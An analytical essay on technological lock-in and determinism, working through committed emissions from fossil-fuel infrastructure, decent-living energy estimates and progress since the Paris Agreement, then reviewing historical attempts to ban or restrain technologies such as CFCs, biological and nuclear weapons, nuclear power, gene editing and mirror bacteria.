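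In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the boom pushes the US into a "fossil-fuel trap", in which almost all invention eventually goes into fossil fuels, if energy policies stay as they were from 2006 to 2020. If the clean-energy subsidies of the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act were permanent, the country would escape the trap, though much later than without the boom. They project that the boom would raise emissions from US electricity in 2100 by 30 to 35 percent. Congress decided in 2025 to end the subsidies for wind and solar power early, so the more hopeful projection no longer matches US policy.

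The projections, including the trap, come from the model's equations and are much less certain than the fall in patents. Shale gas is still available, so it is not a temporary shock, and we cannot tell from the data whether clean invention would recover if the gas ran out. The model also focuses on invention for the American electricity sector, while clean energy has kept growing quickly worldwide. Still, Acemoglu and colleagues find that with a carbon tax and larger subsidies for clean research, the same boom would have made people better off.

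### From towns to a whole civilisation

No one can compare our civilisation with an identical one that did not experience the same shocks, so these results apply to ours only by analogy, and the analogy is better for some questions than for others.

Recovery is easier when most of the surroundings are intact. Davis and Weinstein measured each city's share of Japan's population. Cities that bombers barely touched held 37 percent of the urban population, and people still knew how to build houses and run factories. A shock to the whole world would leave no such reserve, so Hiroshima's recovery is weak evidence about whether an industrial civilisation would rebuild itself after a global war.

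Other countries can also make up for a local accident. If French spinners had never mechanised, British ones would have carried on, and anyone could have adopted the technology later. The blockade affected when and where people used the technology, but neither it nor the other cases are much evidence about whether a technology appears at all. Small shocks to one country should matter even less for the world's technology than for that country's.

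Separate groups of users can keep an alternative technology in use, but this protection weakens as countries become more connected. Clean-energy patents also fell in France and Germany, which did not produce shale gas. Once the whole world depends on one network or design, no such group remains, and returning to the alternative becomes more like moving an air hub than rebuilding a city. The strongest evidence for lasting effects comes from this kind of system, where people gain by joining others and cannot recover what they have spent.

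The length of the shock may also matter. The heaviest bombing lasted five months, and cities recovered. The blockade and the wars around it lasted about a decade and had long-lasting but partial effects, while the division of Germany lasted four decades and moved the air hub permanently. These three cases differ in too many other ways to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because people need time to build around a new situation and reason to believe it will continue. The same subsidy may change much less if investors expect the next government to cancel it.

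## Measurements of the energy system

The return of Hiroshima's population and the airport hub that stayed in Frankfurt show that some paths are hard to leave, but not how hard. Researchers can quantify this for energy because databases list the age, size and fuel of almost every large power station, and engineers know how much carbon dioxide each fuel releases. *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) defines carbon lock-in as the way equipment, institutions and habits reinforce one another and slow a fall in emissions. At the time, fossil fuels supplied about 80 percent of the world's energy.

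### Equipment, institutions and habits

An old power station is hard to displace because its owner has already paid for it. Its revenue only has to cover fuel and upkeep, while a new wind farm's must also cover construction. A tax on carbon can close that gap. Seto and colleagues report an assessment in which it took a tax of up to $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide to justify replacing coal plants early, and more than $1,000 for petrol cars. At typical emission rates, those taxes come to at most 9 cents per kilowatt-hour of coal power and more than $2.70 per litre of petrol. The car figure predates most of the fall in battery prices. It also applies to scrapping cars that still work, and persuading someone whose car has worn out to buy an electric one costs far less.

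Pipelines, refineries and filling stations burn little fuel themselves, but they are worth almost nothing without it, so their owners have a reason to defend its use. Buildings and streets last longer. Houses typically stand for 20 to 30 years in China and more than a century in Australia, and some street plans have survived for thousands of years.

Institutional lock-in is usually deliberate. Adopters in Arthur's model drift into a standard, but companies that profit from a subsidy or permit system use the profits to keep it. The same mechanism can protect a newcomer. Germany passed a law that rewarded investors in renewable power, and the industry that grew around it became strong enough to defend the law when the older utilities lobbied against it. Outside shocks can open the way for such changes, but countries respond differently. After the oil embargoes of the 1970s, France raised the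 nuclear share of its electricity from 25 percent in 1980 to 75 percent in 2012, while Britain's share went from 12 to 19 percent.

Habits are the least studied part. People stop weighing up a journey they make every day, so information campaigns about travel do little, but a break in routine does more. Drivers who received a free bus pass for a month were still using buses more often a month after it ran out, and in Brussels people who had recently moved home were more likely to apply for energy subsidies. Seto and colleagues doubt that such effects last. In a review of 77 studies of travel habits, fewer than a fifth had sound methods, and driving fell in only half of those.

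### One power station, worked through

Only the equipment can be measured in tonnes. The standard measure is committed emissions, or what the equipment will still release in a normal lifetime:

committed emissions = capacity × hours in a year × share of capacity used × emissions per unit of electricity × years left

A 1-gigawatt coal plant, about the size of a large modern unit, generates about 4,640 gigawatt-hours a year if it uses 53 percent of its capacity on average (1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours × 0.53). Coal plants emit roughly 0.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so the plant would emit about 4.2 million tonnes a year, or 167 million tonnes over 40 years. That agrees with the rule of thumb in Seto and colleagues' review that every 6 gigawatts of new coal capacity commits the world to a billion tonnes.

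Now suppose the plant is 11 years old, the average age of China's coal plants in 2018. What it still has to emit depends on decisions that nobody has taken yet:

| What the owner does | Remaining emissions (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Runs it to age 60 at 53% of capacity | 205 |
| Runs it to age 40 at 53% | 121 |
| Runs it to age 40 at 30% | 69 |
| Closes it at age 25, running at 53% | 58 |
| Closes it at age 25, running at 30% | 33 |

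The highest figure is six times the lowest for the same plant burning the same coal. The average American coal plant was almost 40 years old in 2018, so by this method it had almost no future emissions, but many such plants have kept running.

### Adding up the world's equipment

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, estimated the future emissions from the energy infrastructure that existed worldwide at the end of 2018. They had records for individual power stations, for China's cement kilns and blast furnaces, and for four decades of vehicle sales. They assumed lifetimes of 40 years for power stations and industrial boilers and 15 years for ordinary cars. They had no data on individual units in homes and shops, so they assumed the same age pattern as for power stations. They call this their least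 supported assumption, but it changes the total by less than a tenth.

"Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target" (2019) estimated that the world's existing energy infrastructure would emit 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the rest of its life if it were used as it had been in the past. Electricity accounted for 358 billion tonnes, industry for 162 billion and transport for 64 billion. China's infrastructure accounted for 41 percent of the total. The estimate ranged from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes when the assumed lifetimes varied from 20 to 60 years and the use of capacity from 20 to 80 percent. Power stations that were planned or under construction would add 188 billion tonnes if they were completed.

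A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. The budget for 1.5°C above the preindustrial climate was then 420 to 580 billion tonnes, so emissions from existing equipment alone would exceed it. But in the same year, *Current fossil fuel infrastructure does not yet commit us to 1.5°C warming*, by Smith and colleagues, estimated a 64 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C if people retired all such equipment at the end of its life, starting immediately. Its estimate of committed emissions was slightly higher than the earlier one, at 715 billion tonnes, but the chance was still that high partly because the study also assumed deep cuts in other causes of warming. The two results disagree less than their titles suggest, since both assumed that nobody would build new equipment that burns fossil fuel, and people have continued to build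 it.

The newest total comes from Oil Change International's *Existing Fossil Fuels Threaten Pollution 7x the 1.5°C Carbon Budget* (2026), a briefing from a campaign group that wants to end fossil fuel production. It covers the fuel in oil and gas fields and coal mines that companies have already developed. The same coal can appear in this total as fuel in a mine and in the other total as fuel for a power station, so adding the two could count it twice.

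| Date | What is counted | Committed (billion tonnes) | Budget left for 1.5°C | Budget left for 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | Equipment that burns fuel, from Tong and colleagues | 658, or 846 with proposed power plants | 420–580 | 1,170–1,500 |
| 2026 | Fuel in developed fields and mines, from Oil Change International | 897 | 130–150 | about 1,000 |

*Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), the annual count by the Global Carbon Project, a network of climate scientists, gives the upper figure for the 1.5°C budget in 2026, which is less than four years of present emissions. Oil Change International uses the lower figure. The 2°C budget is the Global Carbon Project's figure from a year earlier, about 1,055 billion tonnes, minus a year's emissions. Existing fields and mines would use up most of it, so emptying them and opening no others would bring warming close to 2°C.

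### Are the commitments binding?

Tong and colleagues calculated that emissions would fall by about 10 percent a year if people built nothing new that emits and let existing equipment age out. At the time, staying below 2°C required a decline of about 5 percent a year, so the equipment that existed in 2018 did not rule out that goal. The researchers concluded that how far warming would exceed the Paris targets depended largely on equipment not yet built.

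Planned power plants are easier to abandon than existing ones. In 2015, companies were planning 1,179 gigawatts of coal power that they had not begun to build. By 2024 that had fallen to 355 gigawatts, according to Carbon Brief's *Nearly 60 countries have 'dramatically' cut plans to build coal plants*. Of all the coal plants planned or under construction in 2015, developers cancelled 55 percent and finished a third.

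A finished plant may run less than its owner hoped. Carbon Brief's *New coal plants hit 10 year global high in 2025* reports that China's coal capacity grew by 6 percent in 2025 while output from its coal plants fell by 1.2 percent. In India, capacity grew by 3.8 percent and output fell by 2.9 percent. The typical plant in either country therefore ran about 6 or 7 percent less than the year before. IET's *Worldwide growth in coal plants continued in 2025 despite lower generation* attributes this to record additions of wind and solar power, which met almost all the new demand. The drop may be temporary, and companies with idle plants have an incentive to ask their governments for help. But the share of capacity used matters as much in the formula as the plant's lifetime, and it fell in both countries without plants having to close.

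Closing the dirtiest equipment early would also cost less than one might expect from the size of the energy system. In 2018, power and industrial equipment accounted for more than three-quarters of committed emissions but only about $5 trillion of the $22 trillion value of all emitting equipment. That is about $10 of equipment per tonne of committed emissions. The figure for transport is roughly $230, because vehicles are expensive and wear out quickly. Neither figure includes the cost of replacement, which is usually higher.

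*Quantifying operational lifetimes for coal power plants under the Paris goals* states that committed coal emissions "are not inevitable", and this evidence supports that claim. Committed emissions are a forecast of what plant owners will do if nothing gives them a reason to act differently. The range in Tong and colleagues' total is wide because it includes the effect of such reasons.

### How much of this is survival?

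If billions of people were burning fuel to stay alive, policy could not change most of the energy system, however old its plants were. Peter Haff's argument about the technosphere depended on a similar claim, but he had no figure for it.

*Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) estimates the minimum energy needed for a decent life by listing what such a life requires and adding up the energy needed to supply it. The list is modest but goes well beyond survival. Each person gets 15 square metres of floor space, 50 litres of clean water a day, enough food, a comfortable indoor temperature, health care, schooling and between 5,000 and 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. Everyone over ten has a phone, and each household has a laptop.

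Supplying this to everyone in 2050 would take about 15 gigajoules a year per person, or roughly 4,250 kilowatt-hours, measured as the energy that reaches users. The world average today is about 55 gigajoules and the American average is nearly 200, while some of the poorest countries average less than 15. The 2050 total would be about 149 exajoules (billion gigajoules), less than 40 percent of present use, even though the population would be larger.

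Later estimates are close. Kikstra, Mastrucci and colleagues (2021) arrived at about 156 exajoules, and Hickel and Sullivan (2024) calculated that 30 percent of current energy and material use could give 8.5 billion people decent living standards. These researchers work from similar lists of needs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The low figure also assumes excellent buildings and efficient machines everywhere, and almost equal shares. A family in a draughty house with an old boiler cannot simply choose to live on 15 gigajoules. The figure is too low as an estimate of what people need with the equipment they have, but it is probably about right as a physical minimum. By that measure, most of today's energy use is not needed for survival.

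*Global carbon inequality over 1990–2019* (Chancel, 2022) found that the poorer half of humanity produced 12 percent of greenhouse gas emissions in 2019 and the top tenth 48 percent. On average, someone in the top tenth emitted about twenty times as much as someone in the poorer half. The poorer half accounted for 16 percent of the growth in emissions between 1990 and 2019, and the top 1 percent for 23 percent. Chancel assigns part of companies' emissions to their owners, which raises the share of the rich. Another method would give the rich a smaller share, but only a very different one would make the poor the main cause.

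This doesn't answer one version of the survival argument. A miner in eastern India may use very little energy and still need the coal mine for wages. A garment worker's livelihood may depend on a shopper in another country who has far more clothes than any list of needs would allow. The statistics attribute those emissions to the buyer, but the worker goes hungry if the factory shuts. So survival explains little of what people consume and rather more of why they resist change. That obstacle is real, but it is about income, and a government can pay a miner a pension or bring in another employer without burning the coal.

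### When driving is not a choice

High energy use can also be a necessity. Someone who lives 25 kilometres from work in a suburb without buses drives about 11,500 kilometres a year to keep the job. In an ordinary petrol car, that takes about 860 litres, or 28 gigajoules, which is nearly twice the annual energy allowance for a decent life. The driver may be poor and may dislike driving, but has to drive because of where other people put the houses, offices and roads, mostly long before.

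Car dependence is the strongest case for lock-in in the energy system because it combines three obstacles. Street plans may last for centuries. Each household can decide only where it lives, but a bus route needs many passengers to be worth running. And the habit of driving persists even where buses exist.

But petrol is only one way to meet the need to get to work. An electric car on the same commute would use about 7.5 gigajoules. The distance between home and work is close to fixed for a generation, but the energy needed to cover it can fall by almost three-quarters when an electric car replaces a worn-out petrol one. Keeping a house warm can also take much less energy. Seto and colleagues note that a well-designed building needs little or no heating even in the coldest climates.

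### Garrett's constant

Tim Garrett, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Utah, denies that such savings add up. In *Are there basic physical constraints on future anthropogenic emissions of carbon dioxide?* (2011), he treated civilisation as a physical system that needs energy to maintain everything it has ever built. He measured what it has built by summing the world's inflation-adjusted economic output over all of history. He then divided the world's current rate of energy use by that sum, and found that the ratio hardly changed from year to year.

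*Past world economic production constrains current energy demands* (Garrett, Grasselli and Keen, 2020) finds that the ratio of the world's current energy use to its cumulative economic production was 5.9 ± 0.1 gigawatts per trillion 2010 dollars in every year from 1980 to 2017. Energy use and cumulative production both more than doubled over that time.

If energy use always equals 5.9 gigawatts for every trillion dollars of past output, each year's output raises energy use permanently. In 2017 the world produced about $80 trillion, which should raise energy use by 5.9 × 80, or some 470 gigawatts, about 2.5 percent of the total. Energy use would level off only if output fell to zero. More efficient engines would not help, in Garrett's account, because people use the savings to expand. In 2009 he estimated that just holding emissions level would require building about one new nuclear power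 station a day.

In *Psychohistory revisited*, Cullenward, Schipper and colleagues (2011) objected that Garrett had not shown his ratio to be a law of nature, and that his method leaves out most of what energy researchers know about how technology, prices and policy affect energy use.

There are two further problems. First, a sum over all of history is very smooth because no single year can change it much, and world energy use is fairly smooth too. When two smooth quantities happen to grow at about the same rate for a few decades, their ratio is nearly constant, whatever the reason. Second, the sum never shrinks, so a city destroyed by bombing in 1945 still counts towards today's demand for energy.

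But the relation makes a testable prediction. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), energy demand grew by an average of 1.3 percent a year between 2013 and 2023, about half the rate that the constant implies. A gap of that size lowers the ratio by around 11 percent over a decade. The pandemic explains part of the gap, but a ratio that can drift that much doesn't look like a physical constant, and the drift is in the direction that efficiency would produce.

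Nobody disputes the weaker idea that past growth leaves behind roads, buildings and machines that need energy. The strong claim concerns energy rather than carbon, so even if it were true, it would imply that we should build clean power very fast, but not that doing so is impossible.

*Debt, Growth, and the Carbon Lock-In* (2025) makes a related claim, that a country's cumulative emissions stay largely proportional to its cumulative output even as it cleans up its economy. This is nearly a matter of arithmetic. If a country produces 100 units of output and emits 100 units of carbon a year for fifty years, then cuts emissions to 20 a year while output stays the same, ten years later it has emitted 5,200 units for 6,000 of output. The ratio has fallen only from 1 to 0.87, although yearly emissions have fallen by 80 percent. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how free the country is to change,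 though it is a good measure of responsibility for past warming.

### What has moved since the Paris Agreement

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement, which sets the 1.5°C and 2°C goals, in December 2015. Shortly before that, the Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that estimates the warming policies would lead to, projected about 3.6°C of warming by 2100 under the policies then in force. In Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), the figure is 2.7°C, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C. The UN Environment Programme's latest report, excerpted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), gives 2.8°C.

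A fall of almost a degree in projected warming is large for one decade. Some of it comes from better forecasts rather than from decisions, and the improvement has stopped. The tracker's estimate stayed at 2.6°C from 2021 to 2024 and has since risen slightly. The tracker describes climate action as stalled for five years.

Clean energy accounts for much of the progress. The UN report finds that since 2015, solar and wind power have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels have grown more slowly than people predicted at the time. The think tank Ember counted about 250 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of solar electricity in 2015 and about 2,130 in 2024, doubling roughly every three years. In China, the world's largest car market, electric vehicles made up 56 percent of new passenger car sales in 2025, according to the Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of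 companies and research groups. That market was therefore not locked in as of 2015.

Total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from clearing forests, grew by 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7 percent a year in the decade before. Emissions from fossil fuels reached a record of nearly 38.4 billion tonnes in 2025, by the measure in the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). The Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range from a fall of 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent, so they may not fall at all.

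That fall is also hard to interpret because the Iran conflict disrupted oil supplies through the Strait of Hormuz. Oil emissions fell by 1.9 percent, probably for a short time, while coal emissions rose. The disruption is a temporary shock, like the one that moved cotton spinning in Napoleon's empire, and its lasting effect is just as uncertain. According to IEA's *As an unprecedented shock reshapes the energy world* (2026), the scale of the change depends on how long the shock lasts. The agency expects a permanent change in how the world uses energy, but four of its five scenarios contain only small reductions in demand for fossil fuels, as Beer notes in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels* (2026).

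### Growth on the other side

Clean energy has mostly been meeting new demand rather than replacing existing supply. The Global Carbon Project finds that solar, wind and electric vehicles cover two-thirds of the growth in energy demand. Fossil fuels meet the remaining third, so their use is still rising slowly. Clean energy would have to grow 50 percent faster just to keep fossil fuel use level, and faster still to reduce it. Demand is growing strongly in India, where emissions are on course to rise by 4.4 percent in 2026, and much of that growth goes to people who still use less energy than a decent life requires.

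Electricity demand is rising fastest. According to Axios' *Influential study sees momentum ebbing on cutting global CO2 emissions* (2025), the IEA's 2025 outlook projected an increase of around 40 percent by 2035 under current policies. Electric cars and heat pumps account for some of that increase, but they reduce total energy use.

Data centres are a newer source of demand. IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) projects that they will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, about double what they use now, with artificial intelligence responsible for around three-quarters of the increase. The extra 500 terawatt-hours or so is only about a tenth of the expected growth in the world's electricity use over those years. Solar generation alone grew by nearly 500 terawatt-hours in 2024.

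Data centres may lock in emissions locally. They run day and night and their owners want power soon, which often means gas. By the same rule of thumb as for coal, a new 1-gigawatt gas plant commits about 83 million tonnes of CO2 over its life, half as much as a coal plant. If it lasts as long as the historical average, a gas plant that opens in 2027 to power a data centre will still be running in the 2060s, long after the computers it was built for are gone.

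### Fixed, expensive and open

Warming above 1.5°C is now fixed. The UN report calls it "imminent and unavoidable", and this is the only case in which the measurements support the determinist's language. Delay, rather than physics, made it unavoidable. Smith and colleagues estimated a better than even chance of avoiding it if the retirements had begun in 2018.

Cutting emissions from existing equipment is expensive, but the cost varies enormously. Running a coal plant less means paying for some solar panels and the plant's lost profits. Turning a suburb built around the car into a walkable town would cost more than voters are likely to pay, so it is cheaper to change the cars. The total cost also grows with each new plant, just as the subsidy needed by the lagging technology grows in Arthur's model.

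What people build next and how high warming peaks are both still undecided. The most ambitious path that the UN report now considers possible would limit warming to 1.7 or 1.8°C and bring it back to 1.5°C by 2100. That would take a 45 percent cut in emissions by 2035, and governments' present plans would deliver 11 to 15 percent if carried out in full. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports that every five years at current emissions adds about 0.1°C to the peak. The Climate Action Tracker expects 2.7°C of warming in 2100, or 1.9°C if governments keep every promise they have made, including the long-term ones. That 0.8°C difference depends on what people do with existing technologies and when they do it, and is not fixed by the age of the power stations or the needs of the poor.

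## Technologies that societies stopped, slowed or failed to stop

Determinists don't dispute that societies can close coal plants early, because other sources can supply the electricity. Barnett and colleagues accept that a technology is easy to hold back when an alternative works about as well for nearly the same price, and they put nuclear power in that group. But they argue that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage that nothing else can supply. They give little weight to the absence of human clones, since cloning would take decades to benefit any country.

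Drago called this claim impossible to refute. A fair counterexample would have to meet conditions that can be checked without knowing the outcome. People at the time must have expected the technology to bring a large and quick advantage, and no alternative could have done the same job. Several governments or companies must have been able to build it, and all of them must have gone without it. How long they must have gone without it depends on how soon the advantage would have come. Thirty years without cloning shows little because the benefits would come slowly, but thirty years without a weapon that could win next year's war would be strong evidence.

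### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard gases in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It first required them only to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, but later amendments ended almost all production in rich countries by 1996 and elsewhere by 2010. Members may not trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave countries a reason to join, and a Multilateral Fund helps poorer countries convert their factories. Every country has ratified the treaty, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived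 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

When countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, nobody was selling a good substitute for the CFCs in most refrigerators, though a determinist may attribute the treaty's success to such substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had wound down its research on replacements in the early 1980s and resumed it in 1986, when regulation looked likely. The chemical that replaced CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners went on sale around 1990. A ban can therefore help create the substitutes that later make it look easy. But CFCs never offered any country an overwhelming advantage, so the treaty's success doesn't refute the determinist claim about technologies that do.

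The treaty did change the atmosphere. The scientist Laura Revell, quoted in Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025), says that emissions at the old rate would have destroyed almost the entire ozone layer by the middle of this century. Instead, ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared. At its worst, the 2025 hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010 (WMO, 2026). The hole varies from year to year, so one small hole proves little, but the longer trend is also toward smaller holes.

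An exemption in the treaty also appears to be delaying the ozone layer's recovery. Factories may still use ozone-depleting chemicals as ingredients, because the treaty's drafters assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, put the typical loss at 3.6 percent and find that this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. If the leaks continue, ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level in 2073 instead of 2066. Part of the growth comes from making substitutes for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs and turned out to be strong greenhouse gases. Governments agreed to cut HFCs in the 2016 Kigali Amendment, and world production of them peaked in 2023, according to the UN Environment Ozone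 Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

Members are still paying into the fund, and in November 2026 they agreed to add another $695 million, as EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports. But detection is in worse shape. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that someone was making a banned CFC again, and others traced much of it to eastern China, where emissions then fell. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing. Without that ability, a similar violation could go unnoticed for longer.

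### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing or stockpiling them, took effect in 1975. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and a Russian president did not admit the truth until 1992.

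Determinists could explain Nixon's choice by noting that the United States already had nuclear weapons, and that a cheap alternative would mostly have helped poorer states. But the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too and built biological ones anyway, so having a substitute doesn't guarantee restraint. It is also doubtful that germs offer a decisive advantage, since they act slowly and may infect the side that releases them. The ban has survived, with nearly 190 members, but they have argued about inspections since the United States rejected a draft agreement on them in 2001. The United States has accused Russia and North Korea of keeping offensive programmes, which both deny.

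### Nuclear weapons and tests

Nuclear weapons have spread less than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The atomic bomb is the best case for technological determinism, because it did what no other weapon could and five countries had built it within twenty years of Hiroshima. But governments have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, though Israel, India and Pakistan never joined it and North Korea left in 2003.

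These refusals come closest to meeting the conditions for a counterexample. Many of the countries could have built a bomb and gained a large advantage, yet they have gone without one for decades. American protection gave allies such as West Germany and Japan a substitute, and countries without protection faced heavy pressure. That explains most cases, but not neutral Sweden, which worked towards a bomb and stopped in the 1960s. The determinist claim survives in a narrow form. Nobody prevented the bomb from being built, but the number of countries that had it and the size of their arsenals were open to choice. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now.

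Nuclear testing shows a similar pattern. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing above ground in 1963. A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear explosions, but too few of the required countries have ratified it for it to take effect. In the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. Earthquake sensors make a sizeable test very hard to hide. This restraint is weakening too. Russia withdrew its ratification of the 1996 treaty in 2023, President Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would start testing again, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range warheads expired in February 2026.

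### Nuclear power, dimmed sunlight and vaccine trials

In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the research group AI Impacts looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm it would do to others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three such cases.

Nuclear power is the best-known example. Opponents stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in 1964, Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Germany decided on a shutdown in 2011 and closed its last reactors in 2023. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the losses from such decisions at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says safety rules raised the cost of building American plants tenfold. Until about 1970, each doubling of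 capacity had made reactors cheaper. After that, Arthur's increasing returns ran in reverse. Builders completed fewer plants and learned less from them, so nuclear power stayed expensive, which gave utilities another reason not to build.

The physicist Michael Nielsen concludes from this, in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), that a technology's commercial potential depends partly on public opinion, so nobody can judge it from the technology alone and use it to predict what people will build. Opinion can also swing back. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, Italy's government wants reactors again, and the world's nuclear output set a record in 2024.

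Heninger's other cases involve more money. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might cool the planet for $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring benefits worth a thousand times that, yet climate scientists and activists have stopped even small experiments. They object partly because nobody has shown the method to be safe, but showing this is hard without experiments. The worry is reasonable, because the particles might disrupt the Indian monsoon. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine protects them. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought COVID vaccines forward by more than a month, a gain it values at trillions of dollars.

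The vaccine case looks like a serious counterexample. The advantage was quick and enormous, nothing else could have saved the same time, and many countries could have run the trials, but none did before companies had proved their vaccines with the usual trials. However, researchers first have to grow a suitable strain and find a safe dose, which might have used up the time saved. AI Impacts' own biggest doubt is that the benefits were spread so widely. Pfizer would have sold about as many doses if its vaccine had arrived a month later, so it is unclear how strongly anybody was tempted. Governments would have gained, but the ethics boards that approve trials are blamed when a volunteer dies and get little credit when a vaccine arrives early.

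### Cloned people, edited babies and mirror bacteria

Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys two decades later. Dozens of countries ban human cloning, the UN adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005, and there is no credible report of a cloned child. But couples who want children have other methods, and a state that cloned soldiers would wait eighteen years for them to grow up. Barnett and colleagues are right that this case is weak evidence about technologies that offer quick advantages.

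Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that descendants inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third child followed. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. More than 70 countries prohibit heritable gene editing. Couples can avoid passing on most inherited diseases by screening embryos instead. Pressure on these bans is growing. In 2025 two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, said they would work on embryo editing. That year, three organisations of gene and cell therapists called for a ten-year moratorium.

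Mirror bacteria are a rarer case, because scientists objected before anyone could make them. Living things build proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and the viruses that attack bacteria work by recognising shapes, so they might fail to stop it, and it could spread through people, animals and crops. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards making mirror bacteria, asked researchers not to build them and funders not to pay for the work unless new evidence showed that they would be safe.

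They thought making a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so nobody yet knows whether researchers will follow the request. For now, researchers give up little by following it, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as drugs that the body breaks down more slowly, without making mirror life. But work on large mirror molecules also leads part of the way to a mirror bacterium, and scientists spent much of two meetings in 2025 discussing where to stop.

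### Three attempts that failed

Determinists can point to several failed attempts to stop or contain technologies. In January 1535 Francis I of France, alarmed by Protestant posters, banned the printing of all books on pain of hanging, but he backed down within weeks. Licensing and censorship elsewhere failed to stop the spread of Protestantism, though they worked better in Spain and Italy. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery from the 1770s until 1843 and for decades tried to keep skilled workers at home. But by the mid-1780s a German mill was using a copy of the water-powered spinning frame that Richard Arkwright had patented in 1769, and in 1790 Samuel Slater, who had memorized the design before leaving England, started up another in Rhode Island.

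In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. Prosecutors spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, who had written a free program for encrypting email, but never charged him. The government also proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have scrambled phone calls while officials held a copy of the keys. Buyers didn't want it, a researcher found a flaw, and by 1996 the project had failed. Officials relaxed the export rules in 2000, but many web servers went on accepting the weakened encryption designed to comply with the old ones. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could use it to break into supposedly secure connections.

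These governments all used the technology themselves, but wanted to keep it from others or control what others did with it. Francis employed printers, British mills ran on the machines, and American officials used strong encryption. Their failures are therefore good evidence that a useful technology will spread once somebody has it, but weaker evidence about agreements in which everyone able to build a technology holds back. A determinist could answer that such agreements are even harder to reach. The record on that is mixed, since nearly every country joined the bans on CFCs and biological weapons, but a superpower violated the biological weapons ban.

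Some societies adopted new technologies slowly. Muslims in the Ottoman Empire did not run a printing press until the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. Historians disagree about whether this was because sultans forbade it or because few readers wanted printed books. The press existed elsewhere regardless, but the delay shaped what generations of people in the empire could read.

### What the successes have in common

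| Case | Advantage to a user | Substitutes | Who must hold back | Spotting a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Small | Good, mostly after the ban | A limited number of producers | Fairly easy, from air samples |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Other weapons | Any state or skilled group | Very hard |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | Protection by an ally | States that can make the fuel | Fairly easy |
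| Nuclear power | Moderate | Coal, gas, renewables | Each country separately | Easy |
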